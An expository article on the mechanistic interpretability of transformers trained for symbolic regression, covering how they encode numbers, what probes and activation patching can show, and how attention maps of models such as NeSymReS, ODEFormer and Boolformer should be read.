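# Mechanistic interpretability of transformers trained to perform symbolic regression

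## Symbolic regression, the transformers that perform it, and what it means to explain one

Symbolic regression is the task of finding a mathematical expression that fits a set of input-output data. Ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a formula whose form was chosen in advance, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression must find the form as well. Since 2021, several groups have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to take the data as input and generate a formula directly, token by token.

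Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained network's internal activity to work out which computation the network carries out. Researchers have done a lot of this with language models but very little with transformers that write formulas. The work on these consists of one systematic study, of the model NeSymReS; one exploratory project, on the model ODEFormer; and a handful of attention pictures that developers published with their models. In *Explaining the Explainer*, the NeSymReS study, van Breda and Acar (2026) point out that this gap is a little ironic, because people use symbolic regression for its readable formulas but get them from a network they can't read.

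### The task in miniature

Here is a small instance, with two inputs and five observations.

| x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.141 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.159 |

The expression behind these rows is x1 + sin(x2). Someone working by hand might notice that y rises by one when x1 rises by one and x2 stays the same. They could then subtract x1 from every y and find that the remaining values (0, 0, 1, 0.141, 0.841) depend only on x2 and follow a sine.

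In *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, Makke and Chawla (2023) define symbolic regression as a minimisation problem. Given data points (xᵢ, yᵢ), a class F of candidate functions and a loss such as the squared error Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the task is to find the f in F with the smallest loss. Unusually, F contains every expression that one can build from a fixed library of operations, variables and constants. This set is discrete, so no small adjustment of a number turns x1 + x2 into x1 + sin(x2). The number of possible expressions also grows exponentially with their length.

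Written as a tree, x1 + sin(x2) has + at the root. The left branch is the leaf x1, and the right branch is sin, with the leaf x2 below it. Reading the tree from the root down and from left to right gives the tokens +, x1, sin, x2. This is prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments. It needs no brackets, because + always takes two arguments and sin always takes one. Because the root comes first, a transformer that writes this formula has to produce the + before it writes either term, so any evidence in the data for a sum has to be available at the first step.

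Five points are hardly enough to determine a formula. If every x2 in the table lay between −0.2 and 0.2, the simpler x1 + x2 would fit to within about 0.0013. Differential equations have the same problem. In *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how distinct equations can produce trajectories that are indistinguishable over a finite time, especially when measurements are noisy. The formula any method returns therefore depends partly on which formulas it is biased towards from the start.

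### Searching afresh, or training once

The traditional method is genetic programming, which John Koza applied to symbolic regression by encoding expressions as trees. The program generates a population of random expressions, scores each against the data, keeps those that fit best, alters and recombines them, and repeats until the fit is good enough. It starts over for each new dataset. A pretrained transformer instead does most of its computation beforehand, during training. In *SymFormer*, Vastl, Kulhánek and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 130 million formulas for about 33 hours on eight GPUs, after which it could produce a candidate formula for an unseen dataset in seconds. To do this, the encoder, which takes in the data, runs once, and the decoder, which writes the formula, runs once per token. The network's weights stay the same from one dataset to the next.

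This difference makes the transformer puzzling. We can explain how genetic programming found a formula by reading the log of its search, but the transformer leaves only activations, the vectors of numbers that its components compute as it produces the formula.

### From random formulas to a finished expression

*Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales* (Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues, 2021) presents NeSymReS, a good running example because later models copy most of its pipeline.

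Training needs datasets paired with their formulas, which a computer can generate in any quantity. Biggio and colleagues sampled random expression trees with at most five operators. They gave + and × the greatest weight (10 each, against 5 for − and ÷, 4 for sin, cos or exp, and 1 for arcsin). Each leaf became a variable with probability 0.8 and an integer otherwise. They then simplified the expressions with the algebra package SymPy and stored ten million of them, about 1.2 million distinct. Short expressions recurred most because simplification shrinks long ones.

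For each training example, the program then fills in up to three constants between 1 and 5, picks an interval within [−10, 10] for each variable, and draws up to 500 input points from those intervals. It evaluates the formula at each point and discards points where the result is undefined or larger than 1000 in absolute value. The network receives the remaining points and has to predict the skeleton, which is the expression with each numerical constant replaced by a placeholder. For example, the skeleton of 4.2·sin(0.3·x1) + x2 is c·sin(c·x1) + x2.

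The encoder turns the points into a compact set of vectors, z. The decoder takes z and the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers −Σ log P(eₖ₊₁ | e₁…eₖ, z), which is large when the decoder gives the true next token a low probability. The decoder receives the true earlier tokens during training, but in use it receives the tokens it has already generated.

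NeSymReS uses beam search, because if it took only the most likely token at each step, one poor early choice could spoil the rest of the expression. The program keeps 32 unfinished expressions, extends each with possible next tokens, and retains those with the highest cumulative scores. BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, then adjusts each c in the completed candidates until the mean squared error between the formula's values and the data stops falling. It makes four attempts per candidate, from different starting values. The program returns the candidate with the smallest error after a very small penalty for length.

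Only the encoder and decoder are neural networks. Beam search and BFGS are ordinary code around them, so explaining the transformer requires separating their effects from the network's. Van Breda and Acar did this by restricting their circuit experiments to formulas without constants, which the model can finish without BFGS.

### What happens inside the transformer

Every data point in the encoder, and every token in the decoder, has a vector that the layers update one after another. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for position i at layer l as

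hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l),

where a is the output of the attention heads and f the output of the MLP block (they leave out some normalisation steps). Each layer adds to the vector and overwrites nothing. The running sum has the name residual stream, and because it is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one component put into it.

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v, and then computes

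output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d).

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. An attention map plots the weights α. It shows how much of point j's value vector goes to point i, but not what that vector contains. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a final matrix, the output projection, combines their results into a vector of the full width.

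The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called the "feed-forward" block) applies a linear map, a simple non-linear function and another linear map to each position separately, so only attention can combine different data points in the encoder. A slope or a period depends on more than one point. If the encoder computes such a quantity, some attention head must first have combined information from different points.

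At the end, the decoder multiplies its last vector by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Van Breda and Acar use "component" to mean one attention head or one MLP block.

### Three models

NeSymReS departs from the standard layout in its encoder. If all n data points attended to one another, computation would grow with n², so Biggio and colleagues used an existing design, the set encoder, which passes information between points through m = 50 learned vectors called inducing points. Each block has two attention steps. The inducing points I first attend to the data X to produce a summary, H = MAB(I, X), and the data then attend to that summary to produce the block's output, MAB(X, H). (MAB stands for multihead attention block, which has eight heads followed by a feed-forward part.) For 500 points,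 this requires two attention maps of 25,000 weights each instead of one of 250,000. The summary is also independent of the order of the rows in the table, as it should be.

Because data points in this encoder interact only through the inducing points, interpretability researchers have no attention map that shows how one data point attends to another. After the last block, a pooling stage condenses everything into ten vectors of 512 numbers each, which are the only information about the data that the decoder receives.

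Sources differ slightly on the encoder's depth. Biggio and colleagues list five blocks plus the pooling stage, and *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025) also gives five encoder layers. Van Breda and Acar count six, presumably including the pooling stage.

Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2022) argued in *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* that the skeleton alone is a poor training signal, because one skeleton can take very different shapes depending on its constants, and two different skeletons can look almost alike on the data. Their model therefore predicts the constants too, writing each as tokens for sign, digits and exponent. It rounds constants to four significant digits, so cos(2.4242x) becomes the six tokens cos, mul, +, 2424, E-3, x. BFGS can still refine the constants afterwards. They also preferred random sampling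 to beam search, because beam search tended to produce near-copies such as sin(x), sin(1.1x) and sin(0.9x).

ODEFormer has nearly the same architecture but a harder task. d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained it to take a trajectory, a list of times tᵢ and positions xᵢ, and write the differential equation ẋ = f(x) that generated it. The input does not include ẋ, the rate of change. Older methods usually estimate ẋ numerically and then run a regression on the estimates. ODEFormer predicts the equation directly from the positions, so the derivative is the obvious intermediate to look for inside it. The training trajectories came from random systems of up to six variables. The developers integrated each system over a fixed time span, added noise of up to 10 per cent, and dropped up to half of the points. To choose its final answer, ODEFormer samples 50 candidate equations and picks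 the one with the highest R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when the candidate reproduces the trajectory exactly.

| | NeSymReS | End-to-end model | ODEFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | points with up to 3 variables, plus y | points with up to 10 variables, plus y | trajectory of up to 6 variables, plus time |
| Output | skeleton | full expression | system of differential equations, constants included |
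| Encoder | 5 set-attention blocks plus pooling | 4 layers | 4 layers |
| Decoder | 5 layers | 16 layers | 16 layers |
| Attention heads per layer or attention step | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Width | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Parameters | 24 to 26 million | 86 million | 86 million |

The range for NeSymReS reflects two different decoder sizes given by its developers. ODEFormer has a more troublesome mismatch, which matters whenever a finding names a particular decoder layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Via Learning Differential Equations*, the exploratory project by Slepukhin, Akinkugbe and colleagues, numbers the encoder layers 0 to 3 and the decoder layers 4 to 15. That gives twelve decoder layers, but d'Ascoli and colleagues describe sixteen. The project report doesn't explain the difference; the downloadable model may be shallower than the published one.

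### Three ways the network might do it

Slepukhin and colleagues first hypothesized that ODEFormer's encoder takes a numerical derivative of the trajectory, and that its decoder then tries out analytical functions of x, comparing each with that derivative until one is close enough. As an alternative, they suggested that the model picks up many patterns at once, such as periodicity or long-run behaviour, and classifies the equation from those. The first hypothesis combines two ideas, and either could be true without the other, so it helps to consider three possibilities and try them on x1 + sin(x2).

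The network might follow something like the human procedure of isolating the effect of x1, subtracting it, and identifying what remains. If so, it should compute y − x1 for each point somewhere in its activations, and later steps should depend on that value.

The transformer might search for the expression. If it does, its activations should contain the values of several candidate expressions, such as x1 + x2 and x1·x2, and some measure of each one's error on the data.

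The network might instead recognise the formula from the shape of the data. Plotted over x1 and x2, these data form a tilted, rippled sheet. A network trained on millions of formulas could link "tilt along one axis, ripple along the other" to the tokens +, x1, sin, x2 without computing a leftover or an error.

A network could also combine these approaches, for example by computing a derivative, which is a step in a procedure, and then recognising the derivative's shape. The plausible explanations may also differ by model. An internal search seems less plausible for NeSymReS, because the network would need values for the constants to measure how well c·sin(c·x1) fits, and it never outputs any. This argument rests only on plausibility, and no experiment supports it.

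The search over candidate equations that runs outside the network is distinct from any search inside it. Beam search ranks candidates by the decoder's probabilities and never checks them against the data. In ODEFormer, ordinary code compares the candidates by R² after decoding. If the network itself tests candidate functions against a derivative while generating an equation, as Slepukhin and colleagues supposed, it must do so within its layers, and only the activations could reveal it.

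### Reading information and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to predict some chosen quantity from activations. If a probe recovers y − x1 almost perfectly at every point, that is only weak evidence for the human-like procedure, because y and x1 are both in the input. The encoder may just be carrying the two numbers along, and the probe may be doing the subtraction. The same problem arises with derivatives, since the difference between two neighbouring positions, divided by a fixed time step, is also a simple linear combination. Everything one could want to know about the formula is in some sense present in the data from the start. A successful probe shows that the quantity is easy to extract at a given layer, but it is little evidence that any later layer extracts it.

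Rai and colleagues class probing as correlational for this reason, along with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes attention maps as a guide to where information may travel, which leaves open whether the prediction depends on that information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts both attention maps and linear probes as clues that fall short of a mechanistic explanation.

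Finding out which components cause a behaviour requires intervening in the model. In activation patching, the researcher replaces one component's activation with another value during a run and observes the output. If the model wrote sin before the replacement but not after, the component mattered for sin on that input. The researcher can also disable every component, restore one, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. The components a behaviour needs, which the first test finds, can differ from those that are enough to bring it back, which the second finds. The results also depend a good deal on the replacement value.

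Patching is limited too, because it can show that a head contributes to writing sin without showing what the head computes. The head might detect the oscillation, measure its period, or do bookkeeping that every formula needs. A convincing account of the derivative in ODEFormer, for example, would therefore combine the two kinds of evidence. One would find the derivative in the activations, replace it with the derivative of a different trajectory, and check that the model writes the equation that matches the new value.

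### Why formulas are a good test case

A researcher studying a language model knows neither which features of the text the network represents nor how it represents them. Slepukhin and colleagues chose differential equations to remove most of the uncertainty about which features to look for. Because the mathematics is familiar, researchers can list in advance the quantities a sensible solver might use, such as slopes, extrema, periods, or the eigenvalues that govern a linear system. They can then calculate each one exactly for every input, which nobody can do for the meaning of a paragraph.

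The researcher also has full control over the data. Because they generate each dataset from a known formula, they know which operator produced it and can easily make a matching dataset that, for example, replaces sin with cos but keeps the same input points. Van Breda and Acar use this control to assemble 500 expressions per operator for their experiments. They include only expressions that the unaltered model reconstructs correctly and exclude those that also contain a closely related operator, so that a failure after patching is due to the patch.

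These advantages have limits. A list of sensible intermediates includes only those people thought of, and Slepukhin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may classify equations by patterns that no human pays attention to. Knowing the true formula also doesn't settle which equivalent form the model should write. For (x² + x)/2, Vastl and colleagues found that their transformer had produced the equivalent ln(exp(0.5x²)·exp(0.5x)), which has no + for a researcher to trace.

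## How numbers and functions are represented as vectors

A transformer computes with vectors, so each number in the data must be encoded as part of a vector before the first layer. The encoding matters for interpretability because it determines what a probe could already find in the input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of a vector's entries plus a constant. If a linear probe recovers a quantity as well from the raw encoding as from a middle layer, the layers in between may have contributed nothing.

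### From 2.4242 to tokens or bits

The end-to-end model and ODEFormer encode numbers in the data and constants in formulas the same way, with one token each for the sign, the mantissa (the digits) and the exponent. For example, 2.4242 rounds to 2424 × 10⁻³, so its tokens are +, 2424 and E-3. This vocabulary has 10,203 tokens: 2 signs, 10,000 mantissas (0 to 9999) and 201 exponents (−100 to 100). *Predicting symbolic ODEs from multiple trajectories* (2025) uses the same scheme for a model built on ODEFormer's architecture.

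Each token has its own learned vector. A table of 200 points with ten inputs would produce 6,600 tokens, so to shorten the sequence, Kamienny and colleagues join the vectors for each data point and pass them through a small two-layer network, the embedder, which returns a single vector of 512 numbers. The encoder and decoder learn separate number vectors, so nothing in the architecture links the token 2424 in the data to the token 2424 in the formula. Preprocessing code also rescales the data before it reaches the network, so a probe for a slope has to target the rescaled slope. For the end-to-end model, this code shifts and scales the inputs to zero mean and unit variance. For ODEFormer, it maps time to the range 1 to 10 and divides each coordinate by its starting value.

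A linear probe that reads the three token vectors of a number can only add a score for the sign, a score for the mantissa m and a score for the exponent e. The number itself is a product, ±m × 10ᵉ, which no such sum can match over a wide range. The logarithm of its absolute value is a sum, log₁₀|x| = log₁₀ m + e, so it is much easier to read. The probe still needs training to have arranged the mantissa vectors in a suitable order, because a probe with 513 parameters can't fit 10,000 arbitrary values. Numbers that are close in value can also have very different tokens. For example, 9.999 becomes +, 9999, E-3, while 10.00 becomes +, 1000, E-2.

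This matters when searching for derivatives in ODEFormer. The slope between two neighbouring positions is a linear combination of the positions, but not of their token vectors. A linear probe that recovered the slope would therefore show that the network had turned tokens into something like ordinary values, although the embedder alone might do this. Rounding also adds error. It can shift positions between 1 and 10 by up to 0.0005 each, so a slope between neighbours on the finest time grid in ODEFormer's training data can be off by about 0.02.

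d'Ascoli and colleagues tried three alternative encodings for ODEFormer, and all performed worse. Two of them merged tokens. The other, a "two-hot" encoding, splits a number between the two nearest values on a fixed grid. On a grid containing 2 and 3, 2.4242 would put weight 0.5758 on 2 and 0.4242 on 3, from which a linear probe gets the value back exactly. So ODEFormer did better with an encoding that hides the ordinary value from a linear probe, for reasons its developers don't give.

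Biggio and colleagues worried that very large or small values of y would destabilise training, so NeSymReS converts each number to the 16 bits of the half-precision floating-point standard, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent of a power of two and ten for the fraction. For 2.4242, these are 0, 10000 and 0011011001. The exponent bits encode 16, which gives 2¹ after subtracting the standard offset of 15, and the fraction bits encode 217, so the stored value is 2 × (1 + 217/1024) ≈ 2.4238. *Controllable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2023), which extends NeSymReS, describes the next step, in which an embedding layer maps the bits of each point to a vector of width 512.

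With this 16-bit encoding, a linear probe can recover some numerical information before the model is trained. Between two successive powers of two, the value is an exact weighted sum of the fraction bits. Across the whole range, except for the smallest numbers, exponent − 15 + fraction approximates log₂|x| to within 0.09. The value itself is again hard to recover linearly over that range. Distances between bit patterns are also misleading. For example, 1.999 and 2.000 differ in 15 of the 16 bits.

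Both encodings thus make products look simpler than sums, since log|x1·x2| = log|x1| + log|x2|, whereas log|x1 + x2| can't be split this way. In the running example x1 + sin(x2), the leftover y − x1 is not a linear function of the input bits. If a linear probe could recover it from NeSymReS's activations but not from the bits, that would mean the network had made the leftover easier to read, but not that later layers use it. Van Breda and Acar fitted probes to components that their patching experiments had already shown to be causally important, and concluded that probes mainly pick up correlation.

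### Order in the learned number vectors

The vectors for numbers such as 6 and 7 start out unrelated, so any order among them has to come from training. In *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022) looked for such order in a model that takes the first terms of a sequence and writes its rule. Given 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, it should produce uₙ = uₙ₋₁ + n. One version handles integers in base 10,000, so each integer up to 9999 is written as a sign and a single token. Another handles real numbers with the three-token scheme. For comparison, they also trained "numeric" versions that predict the next terms without writing a rule.

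d'Ascoli and colleagues first plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. The first 100 integers formed a clear sequence, as did the exponents from −40 to 40. They then plotted the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for every pair. Among the integers, similarity was high near the diagonal, where the two numbers are close. Other diagonal lines also appeared, most clearly at multiples of 6 and 12, and were clearer in the model that writes rules. They describe this pattern as a naturally learned base-6 representation.

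That description goes slightly beyond what the plot shows. If numbers six apart have similar vectors, the vectors contain some information about the remainder on division by 6, which would be useful in a task whose operators include modulo and integer division. For a full base-6 representation, the model would also have to treat numbers as digits and calculate with them. Tokens that play similar roles in training can end up with similar vectors even if the model does no such arithmetic. It would help to intervene by removing the part of the vectors that varies with the remainder and checking whether the model starts to get modulo rules wrong, but the study includes no test of this kind.

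The exponent vectors show a more telling contrast between the two versions of the real-number model. In both, neighbouring exponents had similar vectors, as did exponents of opposite sign, such as 20 and −20. But the rule-writing model's similarity plot also had faint lines where one exponent is a whole multiple of the other, while the numeric model's had many parallel diagonals. d'Ascoli and colleagues link the rule-writing pattern to powers, since raising a number to the power k multiplies its order of magnitude by k. Both models receive the same kind of sequence, so the difference suggests that the required output shapes the number vectors, although this evidence comes only from comparing plots by eye.

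The base-6 pattern may not carry over to ODEFormer or the end-to-end model, because their mantissa tokens stand for leading digits rather than whole integers. For example, 2424 is divisible by 6, but this doesn't matter when the token stands for the digits of 2.424.

The encoding visibly affects the formulas. With four significant digits, a term of size 1,000 disappears when added to one of size 10⁹. d'Ascoli and colleagues partly attribute to this their model's tendency to write only the largest terms of its approximation when a function is complicated. Spreading the mantissa over two tokens doubled the precision and worked well for predicting recurrences, but it made the model slightly worse at approximating constants.

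### Matching datasets to formulas

A whole function can also be represented as a vector. *SNIP* (Meidani, Shojaee and colleagues, 2023) trains two transformer encoders side by side, one for data points and one for formulas in prefix notation. Each ends by pooling its input into a single vector. The data encoder uses the three-token number scheme and an embedder like that of the end-to-end model.

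Training is contrastive, which means that it rewards telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Take a batch of formulas with their datasets, and let s be the vector of one formula and v₁, v₂, … the vectors of all the datasets. The score for picking the right dataset v⁺ is

p = exp(s·v⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s·vⱼ/τ),

where τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the score favours the best match. The loss is −log p, plus the same term with formulas and datasets swapped. It falls when sin(x) lies close to its own data and far from the data of, say, x². After about 60 million pairs, the formula vector has to contain information about how the function behaves, although this stage never requires the model to write a formula.

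To test what the vectors contain, Meidani and colleagues predicted numerical properties of one-variable functions from the formula alone. One was the non-convexity ratio, which runs from 0 for a fully convex curve to 1 for a fully concave one. Another was "upwardness", which runs from −1 for a curve that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. They froze the pretrained encoder, trained a small network with one hidden layer on 10,000 formulas, and tested it on 1,000 others. The normalised squared error was 0.073 for the non-convexity ratio and 0.054 for upwardness, where always guessing the mean would score 1. An identical encoder trained from scratch on the same 10,000 formulas scored 0.530 and 0.536. With only 100 training examples, the pretrained encoder explained over 74 per cent of the variance in the non-convexity ratio, compared with 29 per cent for the encoder trained from scratch.

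These properties are therefore easy to extract from SNIP's vectors, though the probe was not linear. The baseline is also weak, because it had to learn to read formulas from 10,000 examples. The comparison shows that pretraining helps, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from matching formulas to data.

Some evidence suggests that a decoder can use this space. Meidani and colleagues attached a decoder to the data encoder and interpolated linearly between two functions' vectors, and the decoded formulas behaved like intermediates between the two functions. This is closer to an intervention than a probe is, but the published illustration covers only a few functions.

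### Two latent spaces shaped on purpose

SNIP's loss never mentions convexity. Two designs from 2026 put more of the desired structure into the loss itself.

Chu, Vishwanath and Ganesh (2026), in *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement*, start from the problem that 2·sin(x)·cos(y) and sin(x + y) + sin(x − y) are the same function but look very different as text. Their model, Latent Equation Embedding, maps a formula and its data to one vector z of 512 numbers. One decoder reconstructs the formula from z. A second, the evaluation decoder, uses z to predict the function's value at a new input x. Because formulas for the same function require the same predictions, training on this task should push their vectors together. Other parts of the loss keep z close to a standard normal distribution, pull it towards the vector that the encoder computes from the data alone, and train the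 encoder to repair corrupted formulas.

On 5,000 formulas, linear probes on z detected whether a formula contained a trigonometric function (AUC 0.91), a division (0.94) or a square or cube (0.86). AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. However, the encoder received the formula as input, and one decoder was trained to reproduce it. The probes therefore confirm that z keeps information that training required it to keep, but they are not evidence that the model inferred a sine from the data.

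Chu and colleagues also interpolated from x to x² in four steps, getting x·cos(tanh x) and x·tanh x along the way. At each step they decoded 32 candidates and kept the one closest to the intended blend, which makes the path look smoother. They leave measuring the central claim, that equivalent formulas lie close together, to future work.

In one of the search methods Chu and colleagues tested, the program adjusts z by gradient descent until the evaluation decoder's predictions fit the data, then uses the other decoder to generate the formula. On clean data from 14 small dynamical systems, this gave an average R² of 0.742, compared with 0.872 for repeatedly re-encoding candidate formulas with the data. Chu and colleagues attribute the lower score to z drifting out of the region where the formula decoder works well. So a vector can produce the right function values through one decoder and still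 produce a poor formula through the other, even in a space built to connect values and formulas.

Moreno Arcas (2026), in *Func-JEPA*, specifies the geometry exactly. The encoder reads a one-variable formula on [−π, π], and the dot product of two vectors should equal

⟨f, g⟩ = mean(f·g) + 0.25 · mean(f′·g′),

with both means taken over the interval. This is a Sobolev inner product, which compares slopes as well as values. Under it, sin x and cos x should be perpendicular, while x and sin x should have a cosine of about 0.67. The program computes each vector's length directly from the function, so the encoder only learns the direction. A separate network learns to turn the vector of f into the vector of f′.

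On unseen functions, the learned cosines correlated with the intended ones at 0.993. The derivative network picked the true derivative from 3,956 candidates 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the best linear substitute, so differentiation, a linear operation in mathematics, is evidently not linear in this space. The distance between equivalent forms of a function was 7 per cent of that between random pairs, but training batches deliberately included such forms with a target cosine of 1. Latent Equation Embedding lacks a comparable distance measurement.

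### What the loss asked for and what it did not

A correlation of 0.993 shows that Func-JEPA's training succeeded, but it provides little evidence about NeSymReS or ODEFormer, which are trained only to predict the next token of a formula. Their loss does not directly require their activations to represent slopes or periods. If the activations do contain them, finding them would be a discovery about how these networks solve the task. The structure in the recurrence model's number vectors was likewise not an explicit training target.

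Some structure in the vectors also follows directly from the input. An encoder that receives only data gives the two trigonometric formulas above identical vectors when they are sampled at the same points, because their data are the same. Placing equivalent formulas together is therefore evidence that an encoder has learned the equivalence only if its input is the text of the formulas.

Moreno Arcas comes close to testing how much structure appears without being trained for. It compares Func-JEPA with SNIP's formula encoder and with an encoder that Lample and Charton trained to integrate formulas, using a loss that included no function values. The first column gives the correlation between the similarity of two vectors and the similarity of the functions' values. The other columns give normalised errors of property predictions, where lower is better.

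| Encoder | Match with function values | Non-convexity | Upwardness | Average value | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.002 | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.805 | 0.084 |
| Lample and Charton | 0.012 | 0.319 | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.044 |
| Func-JEPA | 0.946 | 0.235 | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.390 |

Only Func-JEPA arranges its vectors by function similarity, as expected. But the integration encoder does best on three of the four properties, so a network trained only to output formulas can hold a good deal of readable numerical information without that arrangement. The integration encoder's vectors also have four times as many dimensions as Func-JEPA's, which gives a probe more inputs to use. SNIP's errors are far higher here than in its own evaluation, perhaps because the functions come from a different generator.

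A derivative probe works better on the model trained on integration than on Func-JEPA, placing the true derivative among the top five candidates 97.9 per cent of the time, against 92.9 per cent. But that model's training was already closely related to derivatives, since integration is the reverse of differentiation, and its input was the formula itself. NeSymReS and ODEFormer have to infer any such information from data points.

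## What attention heads pick out in the data

Only attention combines data points in the encoder, so attention maps are a natural place to start looking for slopes and periods. In the end-to-end model and ODEFormer, every point can attend directly to every other, so researchers can plot which points each head connects. Developers have published such plots for three formula-writing transformers. In the exploratory project on ODEFormer, researchers also altered individual points to see how the attention changed.

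### Reading a map of sorted points

For N data points, the attention map of one head is an N × N grid. The cell in row i and column j holds αᵢⱼ, the attention weight from point i to point j. With 100 points, uniform attention would put 0.01 in every cell.

Kamienny and colleagues sorted the points by x before plotting, so shapes in the attention map have a geometric meaning. A bright diagonal means points attend to their neighbours. A bright anti-diagonal links the smallest x to the largest, the second smallest to the second largest, and so on. A vertical line marks one point that all the others attend to.

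Sorting the data only makes the map easier for people to read. The encoder has no positional embeddings, the extra vectors that mark each item's place in a sequence, so shuffling the data only reorders the map's rows and columns. A head with a bright diagonal must therefore identify neighbours from their x values, which arrive as separate sign, mantissa and exponent tokens. Even a plain diagonal is mildly informative, because it shows that training has given nearby x values matching queries and keys.

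### Extremes, singularities and periods

Kamienny and colleagues plotted attention maps of the end-to-end model for an exponential, 1/x and a sine, using 100 points for each function. They showed the first eight heads of each layer, or 32 of the encoder's 64. Some heads concentrate on one region, while others spread their attention widely. Some maps show attention along the diagonal, and others along the anti-diagonal.

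The most striking example is the seventh head of layer 2. For the exponential, it attends to the two ends of the range, near −1 and 1. For 1/x, it attends to the points around zero, where the function diverges. For the sine, the attention map has evenly spaced vertical lines that reflect the function's period. Several other heads reportedly behave similarly.

If this head simply attended to points where y is unusually high or low, it would produce much the same pictures as if it detected three different features. The exponential is lowest and highest at the ends of the range from −1 to 1, the most extreme values of 1/x lie next to zero, and a sine reaches its peaks and troughs at regular intervals. The head could produce this even spacing without measuring a period, because any head whose weights depend only on y will repeat its pattern whenever y repeats. The cube root of x would be a useful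 extra test, because it is infinitely steep at zero but its value there is neither high nor low.

A second set of maps covers sin(x)/x, with 100 points between −20 and 20. Kamienny and colleagues say heads 2, 3 and 4 of the second layer analyse the function's periodicity in a "Fourier-like manner". Fourier analysis multiplies the data by waves whose frequencies don't depend on the data, then adds up the results, as in Σⱼ yⱼ cos(ωxⱼ). A large sum means that frequency ω is present. If these heads worked this way, the stripes in their maps would keep the same spacing when the function's period changed, whereas stripes that just follow high and low values would move with the data. Maps of one function can't distinguish the two, so "Fourier-like" is best taken as a description of how the maps look.

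### Sequences and truth tables

Studying recurrent sequences, d'Ascoli and colleagues published attention maps for eight heads in each of four encoder layers, using one sequence per model. The integer model received 25 terms of uₙ = −(6 + uₙ₋₂) mod n, and the real-number model received 25 terms of uₙ = exp(cos(uₙ₋₂)). Order matters in this task, so a diagonal in these maps connects terms that are close in the sequence. They found that some heads act locally and others over long distances, but the role of each layer was hard to interpret.

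Both rules refer back two terms, so a more specific pattern to look for in the attention maps is a line parallel to the diagonal and two terms away from it. In the real-number model, which uses three tokens per term, the line would be six tokens away. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't connect any head with this lag, so their maps show that heads have different roles but give little sign of how the model finds the rule.

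*Boolformer* (d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues, 2023) gives a sharper example. Its transformer is trained to convert a truth table, which lists a function's output for each combination of input bits, into a formula using only AND, OR and NOT. The encoder has eight layers of 16 heads, again without positional embeddings. Four bits have 16 combinations, which correspond to the corners of a four-dimensional cube. The attention maps list them in the order 0000, 0001, 0010, up to 1111, so an anti-diagonal pairs each corner with the opposite one, where every bit is flipped, such as 0000 with 1111 and 0011 with 1100.

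Head 8 of layer 7 has this pattern for 4-bit parity, the function that returns 1 when the number of ones is odd. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the model compares opposite corners. This would make some mathematical sense, because flipping all four bits turns k ones into 4 − k, which is odd exactly when k is odd, so opposite corners always have the same parity. But many other functions share this symmetry, including "x1 differs from x2". Parity differs from them in that flipping any single bit changes the output. Comparing opposite corners doesn't check that, so the head might help to recognise parity but can't be enough by itself.

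The input format may also favour this pairing. With noise-free data, Boolformer receives only the table entries with the less frequent output, plus a token giving that output. For parity, that leaves eight corners, all odd or all even, so opposite corners always appear together and corners that differ in one bit never do. The pairs that d'Ascoli and colleagues mention all have an even number of ones, which is consistent with this explanation, although they describe the map's axes as covering the full list.

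D'Ascoli and colleagues also plotted attention maps for the multiplication of two 2-bit numbers. The map for head 12 of layer 5 shows a checkerboard of blocks, and those for heads 3, 4 and 5 of layer 8 resemble Hadamard matrices, which are grids of +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Some of this regularity could come from the order in which the inputs are listed. The last bit alternates along the list, so a head that merely connected inputs with the same last bit would produce a fine checkerboard. But they included a random truth table for comparison and report that the structure is clearest for the two non-random functions, so the order of the list is unlikely to explain all of it.

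In the attention maps for multiplication, many heads put most of their weight on the single input 1111, which d'Ascoli and colleagues call more informative than the others. This input represents 3 × 3 = 9, the only product that needs a fourth binary digit. But many heads can also attend to the same input for less interesting reasons.

### Weight times length

An attention map leaves out the value vectors, so a point can have a large weight and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is short. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore plotted value-weighted attention,

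wᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · ‖vⱼ‖,

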